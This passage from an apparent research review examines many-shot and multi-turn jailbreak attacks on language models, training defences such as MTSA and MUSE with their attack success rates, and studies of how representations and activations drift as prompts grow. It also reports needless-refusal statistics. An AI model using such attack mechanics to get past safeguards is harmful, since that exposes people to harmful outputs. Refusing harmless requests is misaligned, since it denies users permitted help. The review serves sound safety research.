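Ackerman and Panickssery also checked whether the training made the model worse at learning useful tasks from examples, as Anthropic had feared. They used a puzzle that the model could solve only by working out the rule from the prompt. Each example paired a row of 16 ones and zeros with a row of "evens" and "odds", and the prompts had up to 64 examples. The fine-tuned model did essentially as well as the original. So training can make a model resist harmful examples without making it worse at in-context learning, at least on one task of this kind. The number puzzles in the training data may have helped.

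On a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, the fine-tuned model refused significantly fewer than the original did, but still refused truly harmful requests. It scored 7.73 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10, compared with 7.85 for the original, a difference well within the margin of error.

The training changed the model's style. In long harmless conversations, the judges preferred the original model's replies 52% to 59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18% to 23% of the time. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. When the judges saw one reply at a time, their ratings of appropriateness did not differ significantly between the two models. Ackerman and Panickssery expected a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations to reduce the change in style.

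### Why the two studies disagree

Ackerman and Panickssery reported a context window of 8,192 tokens for their model, so their 4,000 examples contained at most about 33 million tokens. Anthropic's supervised runs used up to a billion, so Anthropic did not simply train too little. Both groups also trained on harmful examples followed by a harmless answer.

Ackerman and Panickssery attributed their success to the invented speaker labels. They reported that without these labels in the training data, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set.

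Attack length may matter as much. Anthropic trained on up to 10 shots and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 or 65 shots and tested on up to 48. Their tests used harmful requests from new sources, but no attack was longer than the longest in training.

They acknowledged that the slope might turn downwards in longer prompts and suggested that training on longer attacks might then fix it. As evidence against such a turn, they noted that Anthropic saw no change of slope as the number of shots rose into the hundreds. But those models had not had this training, so their steady slope doesn't show that a slope flattened by training would stay flat. Training the same Llama model on 10 shots and testing it on 30 would show how much of the disagreement comes from length. Testing the existing fine-tuned model on 256 shots would show whether the projected failure occurs.

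A pessimistic view is that training lowers the prior for harmful behaviour without weakening the evidence from each example. This fits Anthropic's nearly parallel curves and Arora and colleagues' results for light fine-tuning of small transformers, but not the flat and rising curves in Llama. If only the prior had changed, further harmful examples would still have made a harmful answer more likely.

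Perhaps the fine-tuned model learned to treat a long run of harmful answers as a sign that a refusal comes next. A refusal did come next in every attack in its training data, and learning this pattern would explain the positive slopes. This cue could carry over to new topics and labels but fail on attacks with a different format. All of the many-shot tests used the same basic format, a list of unrelated requests with their answers, so they don't show how well the protection extends to other formats.

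### Training against multi-turn attacks

Other researchers have trained models to resist attacks spread over a real conversation, in which the attacker moves towards a harmful request in small steps. In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an attacking model and a target model against each other for three rounds. Each round used 600 harmful goals and 1,000 harmless prompts, and the conversations had at most five turns.

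Their method scores a reply by how the conversation ends. At some turn with dialogue s, the target produces two possible replies, r and r′. The software continues the conversation from each, and a reward model gives the two endings scores R and R′ for helpfulness and safety. Training then minimises

[ (1/η) ( log π(r|s)/π₀(r|s) − log π(r′|s)/π₀(r′|s) ) − (R − R′) ]²

where π is the model in training, π₀ is its previous version and η is a constant. Suppose neither reply is harmful, but the conversation after r ends with a score of 0.9 and the one after r′ with 0.2. The loss pushes the model towards r, although both replies looked acceptable when it gave them.

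In *MUSE*, Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also trained on early turns, but they found them with a tree search, which explores many possible continuations of a conversation. They measured a turn's risk as the share of explored conversations passing through it that ended in a harmful answer. If the risk exceeded a threshold, the model wrote a safer version of its reply, and they used direct preference optimisation to train it to prefer that version. The training data also included the harmful answers at the end of successful attacks, paired with safer versions. All of this data came from attacks on Llama 3 8B, but they also used it to train two other models.

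The table gives attack success rates before and after training. ActorAttack and RedQueen are multi-turn attacks by other researchers, and neither group used them to produce its training data.

| Training method | Model | Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTSA | Zephyr 7B | MTSA's own attacker | 74.5% | 23.5% |
| MTSA | Zephyr 7B | ActorAttack | 43.5% | 12.5% |
| MTSA | Zephyr 7B | RedQueen | 57.5% | 19.5% |
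| MTSA | Llama 2 7B | MTSA's own attacker | 50.5% | 24.0% |
| MUSE | Llama 3 8B | MUSE's own attack | 36.0% | 1.5% |
| MUSE | Llama 3 8B | ActorAttack | 14.0% | 1.0% |
| MUSE | Llama 3 70B | MUSE's own attack | 44.5% | 5.5% |
| MUSE | Qwen 2.5 7B | MUSE's own attack | 78.5% | 47.5% |
| MUSE | Qwen 2.5 7B | ActorAttack | 57.0% | 14.5% |

Ordinary direct preference optimisation had already reduced the success rate of MUSE's own attack on Llama 3 8B to 3.5%, so the early turns were not the main source of the improvement in every model. The extra data helped most against ActorAttack on Qwen, where the ordinary method only reduced the success rate to 38.5%. MUSE's protection also carried over unevenly to single-message attacks. The success rate of an attack that uses other languages fell from 80% to 42.5% on Llama 3 8B but stayed at about 75% on Qwen.

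Ordinary ability changed little in either study. MTSA raised Zephyr's MT-Bench score from 6.76 to 6.78 and lowered Llama 2's from 5.64 to 5.57. MUSE lowered Llama 3 8B's score from 7.14 to 6.71, but the model's accuracy on school mathematics stayed at 78%. The evidence on needless refusals is less clear. Guo and colleagues reported better results for both of their models on XSTest, a benchmark for needless refusals, but also a 5.62% increase in the rate of such refusals. The main results for MUSE don't include a test of this kind.

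Neither group tested many-shot attacks, and the protection may not fully carry over to them. Much of the training teaches a model to change course early in a conversation, before the harmful request arrives. In a many-shot attack, the attacker writes all of the earlier replies, so the model's first chance to refuse comes at the end. MUSE's training on the last turn of successful attacks is closer to this situation, but those conversations build up to a single request, whereas a many-shot prompt contains dozens or hundreds of separate harmful answers.

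## How representations reorganise as a prompt grows, 2025 to 2026

Task vectors are one way a prompt can affect a model's answer through its activations. Since 2025, researchers have found that long prompts can also change how a model represents individual words and statements.

The studies provide good evidence that representations change as the prompt grows, and partial evidence that this change causes the model to behave differently. They did not test many-shot attacks, so they are not evidence that the same change happens there.

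### Words on a hidden grid

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave familiar words new relationships that existed only in the prompt. They arranged 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4 × 4 grid and linked each word to its horizontal and vertical neighbours. They took a random walk over the grid and recorded the word at every step. If "car" lies between "apple" and "bird", part of the walk might be "apple car bird car apple". A language model, usually Llama-3.1-8B, received this list and had to predict the next word. Any neighbour of the last word was a valid continuation, so they measured accuracy as the total probability the model gave to those neighbours.

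To see how the model represented the words, Park and colleagues averaged each word's activations over the 50 most recent tokens and plotted the averages along the first two principal components. As the walk grew longer, the words came to form a grid, with linked words next to each other. The grid was wider in the middle than at the edges, which the researchers attributed to the walk visiting the central words more often.

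Similar maps appeared for words arranged on a ring and on a hexagonal lattice, and in four other Llama and Gemma models. Deeper layers matched the arrangement in the prompt more closely than early ones. For example, one prompt placed "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides of a ring. Their representations were close together in layer 6, as the words' ordinary meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides around layer 26.

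The new structure did not always replace the old one. Park and colleagues also shuffled the days of the week and placed them on a ring in the new order. The first two principal components still showed the ordinary week, and the shuffled ring appeared only in the third and fourth. The model's predictions still shifted from the ordinary week to the shuffled order as the prompt grew. A model can therefore follow a new pattern while the familiar one still dominates its activations.

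### Dirichlet energy

Two-dimensional plots of activations with thousands of dimensions can be misleading, so Park and colleagues also measured how close linked words were. Dirichlet energy is the sum of the squared distances between the activations of linked words:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², summed over all links between words i and j

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i. The researchers' own formula counts each link in both directions, which doubles every value but doesn't affect comparisons.

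In an invented example, three words form a chain, with "apple" linked to "car" and "car" to "bird". Each activation has only two numbers. "Apple" and "bird" start close together because both are living things, and "car" starts far from them.

| | apple | car | bird | Squared distance, apple to car | Squared distance, car to bird | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (0, 0) | (4, 1) | (0, 2) | 17 | 17 | 34 |
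| After | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The energy falls from 34 to 2 because "car" has moved between the two words it is linked to. But the energy would also fall if all the activations shrank, and it would be zero if every word had the same activation. One solution is to divide the energy by the sum of the squared distances between all pairs of words, linked or not. The squared distance from "apple" to "bird" is 4, so the normalised energy falls from 34/38 ≈ 0.89 to 2/6 ≈ 0.33. Halving every coordinate would leave these ratios unchanged.

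In Llama, the energy fell as the prompt grew and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model learns the structure before it can make valid predictions. The order fits that explanation, but it doesn't show that the map produces the predictions.

### The energy-minimisation account

Park and colleagues hypothesised that the model in effect runs an optimisation that lowers the energy as the context grows. This resembles the account of in-context learning as gradient descent, except that the optimisation would act on the words' representations.

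Their mathematical argument starts by giving each word a single number and finding the numbers that minimise the energy when the sum of their squares is fixed. The lowest energy comes from giving every word the same number, which is useless as a map. The next solution is the one with the lowest energy among those orthogonal to the first. For the chain of three words, it is proportional to −1, 0 and 1, which puts "apple" at one end, "car" in the middle and "bird" at the other. For larger graphs, a further solution provides a second coordinate, and plotting the two together often gives a recognisable picture of the graph.

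If activations minimise the energy without collapsing, their first two principal components are provably exactly these coordinates. In Llama, the components matched the coordinates closely for the grid (cosine similarities of about 0.95) and the ring (0.93 to 0.94), but less closely for the hexagonal lattice (about 0.75).

The proof explains why the plots look like the graph, but it doesn't show that the model performs an optimisation. Any process that moves linked words closer together could produce similar plots.

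The account also suggests why accuracy rises slowly at first and then quickly. Early in a walk, the links seen so far may form several separate clusters. The energy can then be zero if all the words in each cluster share one activation, so minimising it doesn't map the words within a cluster. Once most of the words are connected, this solution is no longer available, and minimising the energy reveals the layout. The change resembles percolation, in which adding links at random suddenly joins small clusters into a large one. In Park and colleagues' tests, accuracy began to rise quickly at a later point for larger grids, following a power law. But they called the analogy loose because their graphs were too small to test percolation theory properly.

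### Could the model just be copying?

A simpler strategy would be to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and repeat what came next to it. If this works whenever the current word has appeared before, its accuracy after l randomly chosen words from a graph of n words is

p = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ

With 50 words in the graph, a perfect copier would reach about 64% accuracy after 50 words of context. Park and colleagues found that this copier's accuracy curve did not match Llama's on a ring of 50 words or a grid of 25, and neither did the curve for a copier that required two earlier appearances. These comparisons rule out perfect copying after one or two appearances, but real attention heads may copy less reliably and improve with repetition.

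Arditi (2026) argued in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that a model can do the task by copying. Consecutive words in a random walk are always neighbours, so an induction head that repeats whatever followed the current word earlier always makes a valid prediction. Removing the heads in these circuits made the model substantially worse at the task. Arditi also proposed that the map could form even if the model doesn't use it to choose the next word.

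The three-word chain shows how this could happen. An induction circuit includes a head that copies information about the previous word into the current activation. Suppose each activation becomes half the word's own vector plus half the previous word's vector. The word before "apple" or "bird" is always "car", and the word before "car" is "apple" half the time and "bird" the other half. From the starting positions in the table, the average activations become (2, 0.5) for "apple", (2, 1) for "car" and (2, 1.5) for "bird". The words now lie on a line in the correct order, and the normalised energy has fallen from 0.89 to 0.33, as in the table. In this case, mixing each word with its predecessor is enough to produce the map, without any search for the graph's structure.

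*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses the word grid to compare ways of building models. It marks when copying an earlier continuation becomes possible, but does not treat this as an upper limit on what a model can learn about the graph.

### Does changing the map change the predictions?

Park and colleagues ran a small causal test. They changed the last word's activation so that its position along the first two principal components matched another word's, then checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word.

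| Change to the last word's activation | Ring | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 17% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% |
| Two components matched | 61% | 57% |
| Three components matched | 77% | 68% |

The components affect predictions, although Park and colleagues called the causal relationship incomplete. The test doesn't settle the dispute over copying, because if an activation moves to the usual position of "car", an induction head may treat the current word as "car" and repeat the word that followed it earlier in the prompt. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, replicated the map and tried to reconcile the two accounts.

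Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, concluded that Llama-3.1-8B both copies links and represents the wider graph structure. They alternated between walks over a grid and walks over a ring in the same prompt. When both graphs used the same 16 words and the prompt contained equal amounts of each walk, PCA showed the two structures in separate directions. They argued that copying alone would have produced a single blend.

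They also took the activation at the last word of a grid prompt and inserted it into a ring prompt that ended in the same word. In late layers, this transferred almost all of the preference for grid neighbours, including neighbours whose links the ring prompt had never shown. But the grid prompt could have shown those links, and a late activation carries the model's prediction whether it came from a map or from copying.

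In another test, Kowalyshyn and colleagues computed one steering vector from the average difference between grid and ring activations. Adding it to new ring prompts recovered about 45% of the difference in predictions, while random vectors and vectors computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect. This result is better evidence that the model represents the type of graph, although the vector had much less effect on specific links the prompt had not shown.

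One of their measurements does not fit the energy account, which predicts that normalised energy falls as the prompt grows. Their version of it rose from 0.785 at about 200 tokens to 0.828 at about 1,400. The second figure has an uncertainty of 0.076, so the rise may be noise.

### Having a representation and using it

A model that uses the map to continue a walk may still be unable to use it for anything else. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call a representation "deployable" if it helps cause the model's response and "inert" if it is present but does not.

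The researchers tested Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and OLMo-2 with 13 billion. Each graph was a grid or line of 16 or 25 words, and the models generally formed maps of these graphs. For each model and graph, the researchers chose the prompt length that gave the clearest map.

The first experiment changed only where the walk appeared. In one condition it was in the assistant's reply, and the model continued it directly. In the other it was in the user's message, so the markers between the two turns separated it from the model's prediction. The models reliably gave valid next words in the first condition but did poorly in the second, and longer prompts did not help. The maps were about equally good in both conditions, or slightly better in the second.

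Copying heads could explain part of this result. When the model continues a walk directly, a copying head can match the current word to its earlier occurrences. After several markers, the current token is no longer a word from the walk, so the head has nothing obvious to match.

The second experiment tested whether the models could use the map for a new task. After the walk, the prompt gave examples that paired each word with the word one or two steps below it on the grid. The model then had to apply the rule to a new word. The best accuracy, on the 4 × 4 grid, was about 40% for both rules. Choosing a random neighbour would give 33% on the one-step rule. A neighbour is never the right answer for the two-step rule, so 40% there is better evidence that the models used some of the grid's structure.

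The models could learn these rules when the prompt gave the coordinates of each word, and some exceeded 75% on the 4 × 4 grid. The same words' activations also matched the grid less well in the examples than in the walk, so much of the map seems to have been lost when the words appeared in a new setting.

Lepori and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, which all write out intermediate reasoning before answering. Some of these models did much better on lines, but accuracy collapsed on grids. The Gemini models made almost no mistakes when the prompt described the layout. These models date from 2025, so the results may not hold for the most capable current ones.

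The models could not use the map well in these tasks. Lepori and colleagues did not alter the representations and measure what happened, so the map may still have had some effect. But their results do show that a clear structure in a model's activations is not enough to predict what the model can do. This also matters for attacks, where turn markers and a new question separate the examples from the model's answer.

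### Straighter paths in some tasks but not others

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, measured a different property of the activations. They treated the activations for successive tokens as points on a path and asked how sharply the path turns. If xₖ is the activation at token k, then each step and the angle between it and the next are

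vₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ

cₖ = arccos[ vₖ · vₖ₊₁ / (‖vₖ‖ ‖vₖ₊₁‖) ]

A path through the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) is straight, so it turns by 0°. If the last point is (1, 1) instead, the path turns by 90°. Hosseini and colleagues averaged these angles over a sequence and measured how much smaller the average was in a later layer than in the first, a difference they called "straightening". A straight path might make the next token easier to predict, because the model could continue in the same direction.

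The experiments used the base version of Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters. On 600 passages of natural text, the path straightened most in layers 15 to 25, and shuffling the words greatly reduced the effect. In random walks over a 6 × 6 grid, the path became straighter as the context grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens. Straightening also had a correlation of 0.99 with the scores the model gave to valid neighbours. That figure comes from averages at only five context lengths, and many quantities that rise with context would correlate strongly over so few points.

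Hosseini and colleagues tried to rule out copying by testing the model on new five-word walks. Inserting the test walk once near the start of the prompt barely changed the scores, so the model was not relying on having seen the exact sequence, though it could still have copied individual links.

In a harder version, each of the grid's 16 positions stood for a group of four similar words, such as animals or foods, and the prompt showed one word from the group at random. The model gave higher scores to valid neighbours even when the prompt had never shown the two words together, though the effect was smaller than for pairs it had seen. Literal copying can't explain this, but the looser matching that Olsson and colleagues found in some induction heads might, because the words in each group had similar meanings.

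The pattern changed when the prompt contained questions and answers. Hosseini and colleagues gave the model eight examples of tasks such as naming the capital of a country, then a test question. Using only cases where the model answered correctly, they measured how straight the path was through the question, the formatting before the answer, and the answer. With more examples, the path through the formatting became steadily straighter. The path through the question became less straight after the first example. The path through the answer did not change significantly for capitals, but for a set of riddles it became significantly less straight after eight examples.

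The researchers concluded that models use different mechanisms for different kinds of context, and that only some of these mechanisms straighten the path. They did not change the geometry to see whether predictions changed too, so the study is evidence that representations change, but not that straightening causes better predictions. Many-shot attacks consist of questions and answers, so the result for grids is a poor guide to how representations behave in those attacks.

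### When a model's representation of facts reverses

Conversations can change how a model represents whole statements. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this mainly in the 27-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 3. They wrote yes/no questions, added "Yes" or "No" as the answer to each, and recorded the model's activation at that word. They then trained a probe to find a direction that separated factual answers from false ones.

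To get a margin, they subtracted the probe's score for each question's false answer from its score for the factual one, then added up the differences. If the factual answer scores 2 and the false one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 1, it adds −2. A negative margin means the probe now classifies the false answers as more factual overall.

The researchers first told the model it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of wrong answers. After three exchanges, the margin for unrelated questions had become negative. The direction might have represented the answer the model was supposed to give rather than factuality, so they included opposite-day prompts when they trained the probes for their other experiments.

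They then replayed two existing conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which it makes increasingly extravagant claims about chakras. The margins for general questions stayed roughly the same, but those for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. The table shows how often the model itself favoured the correct answer.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
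|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

Replaying a script that the model had not written had a similar effect to a live conversation. In a scripted argument about consciousness, the representations switched back and forth as the model took each side. Clearly fictional stories had much weaker effects. Lampinen and colleagues therefore suggest that the model's representations follow the role it is playing, and that its knowledge of the facts may not have changed.

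The version with 12 billion parameters showed similar but somewhat weaker changes, and the one with 4 billion changed little. The researchers could not separate the effect of size from that of the 4-billion model's weaker ability to use context. They also reproduced the opposite-day result in Qwen3 14B, but that model's answers to the questions about consciousness were too unreliable for them to test the longer conversations.

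The probes measured activations after the answer had appeared, so they can't show what caused the model to choose it. In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues steered the model just before it answered. Without a conversation, their steering vector made the model more likely to answer "yes". After the conversation, it made the model more likely to answer "no" to the questions about chakras, but its effect on the questions about consciousness was similar to before. The same intervention can therefore have different effects as a conversation develops, which also matters for defences that rely on fixed probes.

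### Could the same changes happen in an attack?

None of these experiments measured whether a model refused harmful requests, but two findings make a link between the changes in representations and the loss of refusal plausible. First, Lampinen and colleagues found that replaying a script is enough to change representations, and many-shot attacks also use invented dialogue. Second, the changes were larger in larger models, and Anthropic found that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to need fewer examples before they complied.

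However, the representations of general facts in Lampinen and colleagues' study barely changed after a conversation about one topic, whereas many-shot attacks with varied examples can succeed on a category of request missing from the examples. If the same process explains both results, the examples would have to change something broader than the representation of their topics, such as the role the assistant plays.

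To test the link directly, researchers would need to add more examples before a fixed harmful request and track how the request's activations move, then reverse that movement and check whether the model refuses again. Later studies of activation drift measure this movement.

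## Implicit weight updates and activation drift under attack, 2025 to 2026

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tracked how the activation of a harmful request moves as more examples of harmful compliance come before the request. In the two chat models they examined, the activation moved steadily towards those of harmless requests. They argue that this drift happens because reading harmful examples has the same effect on a model as fine-tuning it on them.

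An algebraic identity from 2025 gives a change to a model's weights that would exactly replace a prompt. If an argument based on this identity is right, a long prompt temporarily does what an attacker with access to the weights could do permanently, and a defence could try to cancel the implied weight change.

### Replacing a prompt with a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, derived the identity for a transformer block, which is an attention step followed by an MLP. Let A(x) be the attention output at the last position when the model reads only the query x, and A(x) + ΔA the output when the examples come first. The MLP begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix W. With the examples in the prompt, it computes

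W(A(x) + ΔA) = W·A(x) + W·ΔA

To get the same result without the examples, add a matrix M to W. The new product, (W + M)·A(x), equals the one above if

M·A(x) = W·ΔA

One solution is

M = W·ΔA·A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

The implicit weight update M works because A(x)ᵀ·A(x) equals ‖A(x)‖², which cancels the denominator. The only condition is that A(x) is not zero. The rest of the MLP then receives the same numbers as before and produces the same output.

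Suppose W is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The attention output is (1, 0) for the query alone and (0.6, 0.8) with the examples, so ΔA is (−0.4, 0.8) and ‖A(x)‖² is 1. Multiplying ΔA as a column by (1, 0) as a row gives the update:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| W | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| M | (−0.4, 0) | (0.8, 0) |
| W + M | (0.6, 0) | (0.8, 1) |

The new matrix turns (1, 0) into (0.6, 0.8), the same vector the MLP would have received from W if the examples had been in the prompt.

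M is a column times a row, so it has rank one. Adding it to W changes the output for vectors along A(x) but not for vectors at right angles to A(x). Here, W + M still leaves (0, 1) unchanged.

Other updates also turn (1, 0) into (0.6, 0.8), such as the rotation with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Dherin and colleagues choose the update with the smallest sum of squared entries and prove that it is unique. The sum is 0.8 for M and 1.6 for the rotation.

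In a real transformer, the attention output also bypasses the MLP and goes straight into the residual stream. Dherin and colleagues account for this by adding ΔA to the MLP's final bias, a constant vector that the MLP adds to its output. This part of the update works like activation steering. Repeating the calculation at each layer extends the identity to the whole network. In a 10-layer transformer they trained on linear regression, the output with the prompt matched the output with the updated weights to about one part in a million.

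### The identity in real language models

Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the identity to every token position and to blocks with layer normalisation, which rescales activations. They checked it on a small transformer trained on regression and left language models to future work.

In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) adapted the implicit weight update to Gemma, Llama, Falcon and other current models. In one test, they asked a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars, as told by a slightly annoyed robot. They then removed the prompt and computed new weights before each token. With 32-bit arithmetic, the updated model chose the same token at every step as the original model had with the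 prompt. With a less precise 16-bit format, 87.5% of the tokens matched, and a more stable version of the update raised this to 100%.

The identity therefore holds for real language models, apart from rounding errors. But it also holds when the prompt contains no worked examples to learn from, as with the Mars prompt.

### Why the identity doesn't show that a model is learning

The derivation does not depend on the meaning of the context. A string of random words also changes the attention output, and the formula turns that change into a weight update. If the random words moved the output from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), the update would be the same as the one in the table. Dherin and colleagues point out that the identity holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network.

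The equivalence between a prompt and an implicit weight update also holds for attacks that fail. If a model refuses after 4 harmful examples and complies after 128, both prompts have implicit weight updates, so the existence of an update can't explain the difference. An explanation has to show that the two updates differ in some relevant way.

The update also depends on the query, whereas fine-tuning applies the same update to every query. Another query might have an attention output of (0, 1) without the examples and (0.6, 0.8) with them. The original query's update leaves (0, 1) unchanged, so this query needs a different update, with rows (0, 0.6) and (0, −0.2).

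A single weight update can sometimes approximate a prompt's effect on several queries. Dherin and colleagues used a one-layer transformer trained on regression to look for the single update that best reproduced a prompt's effect on up to 100 queries. The more queries they used to find the update, the better it worked on 100 others. Some of the prompt's effect was therefore common to many queries, as it would be after fine-tuning. Nobody seems to have tested whether this is also true of a many-shot attack.

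Goldwaser and colleagues caution that even though a context can be expressed as a change of weights, this doesn't imply that the transformer carries out this learning algorithm. They note that infinitely many updates would give the same output. They prefer rank-one updates spread over all the layers because these are small and easier to interpret, but that isn't evidence that the model uses them.

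### Is the implicit update a gradient step?

As a model reads more tokens, the implicit update changes. Dherin and colleagues showed that each change has the form of a gradient step on some loss, but they noted that this is true of any sequence of weights. For example, if a weight w moves from 3 to 5, even at random, it has taken a step of size 1 down the gradient of the loss −2w.

Their evidence that the updates resemble real learning comes from another regression experiment. They gave a one-layer transformer a series of examples in its prompt, and separately fine-tuned its MLP on the same examples. Both reduced the error similarly, and the implicit updates were close in direction to the fine-tuning gradients. With suitably chosen weights and linear attention, the implicit update is exactly a gradient step, as in the constructions from 2022.

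This supports the comparison with fine-tuning for a small network trained only on linear functions with two inputs. It is much weaker evidence about a chat model reading a dialogue, because the chat model has many layers and has learned to refuse some requests. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi had earlier tested LLaMA and found differences between in-context learning and fine-tuning even on ordinary language tasks.

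### Measuring activation drift

Chen and colleagues measured drift in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They first fitted two PCA axes to the models' activations on equal numbers of separate harmful and harmless prompts. They then placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 examples of harmful compliance before a fixed harmful request and plotted the activation at the final token.

With one example, the points lay mostly among the harmful prompts. They moved steadily towards the harmless prompts with 2, 4 and 8 examples, and with 16 they were all on the harmless side. The pattern was similar in both models.

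The researchers made a good choice in fitting the axes to isolated requests and keeping them fixed. If they had fitted new axes to the many-shot prompts, PCA would probably have found a direction that separated short prompts from long ones, whether or not it was related to safety. Movement along the fixed axes is at least movement in directions that distinguish the isolated requests.

Earlier studies of other jailbreaks reported similar changes. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) found that the weight changes from safety training acted more strongly on the activations of unsafe prompts than on those of safe ones, but that jailbreaks weakened this effect to about the level seen with safe prompts. *JailbreakLens* (2024) found that every jailbreak it examined suppressed signals associated with refusal and strengthened those associated with an affirmative answer. Many-shot attacks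 may therefore also make harmful requests look more like harmless ones inside the model.

### What the plot leaves unclear

The PCA axes show the greatest variation among the prompts, which could include differences in topic, wording or the expected form of the answer, so they need not represent harmfulness. Chen and colleagues describe the axes as mainly capturing the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, but a chat model also tends to refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones, so the axes could reflect refusal instead. The plot therefore doesn't show whether the examples kept the model from recognizing the harm or made it less inclined to refuse.

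Measuring activations at the final token may pick up the refusal signal more than the harmfulness signal. Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal at the last marker after a user's message, and the harmfulness signal at the user's last word. If the final token in the drift experiment was such a marker, a model could still represent the request as harmful while its activation moved to the harmless side of the plot.

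The activation at the final token also encodes the model's prediction of how its answer will begin. To reduce noise, Chen and colleagues used harmful questions that all opened with the same words and answers that all had the same layout. A model could learn this layout from a few examples and predict it for the next answer. Its final activation might then move simply because it was about to write a list instead of an apology. In that case, the drift would reflect the change in the answer without causing it.

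*Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (2024) found that harmful and harmless activations overlapped in most layers, and no straight line or flat surface separated them. Under other jailbreaks, the activations scattered widely in some layers, and in the middle layers they moved closer to those of harmless prompts. A clean separation along two axes may therefore depend on which layer the researchers plot. Chen and colleagues do not report the layer or the number of requests behind their plot.

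They describe the drift as nearly linear and suggest that each example adds a small, consistent displacement. But the number of examples doubled between clusters. If the clusters are evenly spaced, going from 8 to 16 examples moved the activation only as far as going from 1 to 2 did, so each additional example would move it less than the one before.

### The argument that reading examples equals fine-tuning

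Chen and colleagues' argument begins with an attacker who can change the model's weights θ. The attacker has N pairs of harmful questions and answers, and gᵢ is the gradient of the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answer in pair i. One gradient step on all the pairs changes the weights to

θ − α Σ gᵢ

where α is the step size.

An attacker who can only write prompts puts the same pairs in the context instead. Chen and colleagues use a version of Dherin and colleagues' identity that removes a prompt's tokens one at a time and replaces each with a change to the MLP weights. They treat these changes as steps of gradient descent.

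They then ask how such a step would move the activation Z of the harmful request. Let J describe how much Z changes when each weight changes slightly. For a small step of size η, averaged over the examples,

Z(θ − (η/N) Σ gᵢ) ≈ Z(θ) − (η/N) Σ J·gᵢ

This is a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve with a straight line. Suppose the model has only one weight, θ = 3, and the activation Z is θ², or 9. At θ = 3, Z changes 6 times as fast as θ. If a gradient step lowers θ by 0.1, the expansion gives an activation of 9 − 6 × 0.1 = 8.4. The exact value is 2.9² = 8.41.

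Chen and colleagues conclude that many-shot jailbreaking and fine-tuning move the activation in the same direction, because the pairs in the prompt are the same as those in the fine-tuning data. In some places they say only that many-shot jailbreaking can be interpreted as fine-tuning, but elsewhere they say they prove an equivalence and that the direction "perfectly aligns" with explicit fine-tuning on harmful data.

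### The missing link in the argument

The expansion correctly describes how a small gradient step would change the activation, but it doesn't show that reading the examples causes such a step. In the one-weight example, the calculation gives the new activation if θ falls by 0.1, but it doesn't establish whether a prompt has the same effect as lowering θ.

The left side of the formula is the activation after a gradient step, with no examples in the prompt. The drift experiment measured the activation with unchanged weights and the examples in the prompt. To prove an equivalence, Chen and colleagues would have to show that these two activations match. They define the updated activation as the result of a gradient step, so they assume the equivalence they need to prove.

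The formula comes from *COLD-Steer* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026), a steering method that deliberately simulates a gradient step. It calculates how fine-tuning on a few examples would change an activation, then makes a similar change while the model runs. One version computes the gradients for the examples, then runs the model on a new prompt twice, once with its original weights and once with slightly altered ones. It uses the difference to estimate the effect of a full step. The method needs far fewer examples than some alternatives. This shows that a simulated gradient step can change behaviour, but a model that merely reads examples doesn't carry out these calculations.

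Dherin and colleagues' identity doesn't fill the gap either. It gives an exact weight update for a harmful prompt, but the update depends on how the tokens change the attention output. Unlike the gradients gᵢ, it doesn't measure how probable a harmful answer is under the model. The identity would be just as exact if the examples showed an assistant refusing every request, although a gradient step on those examples would train the model to refuse.

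Chen and colleagues' argument therefore combines a true statement about any context with a true statement about small gradient steps. Neither implies that the implicit update from a harmful prompt resembles the update from harmful fine-tuning. The two updates could still be similar in particular trained models, but researchers would have to measure this.

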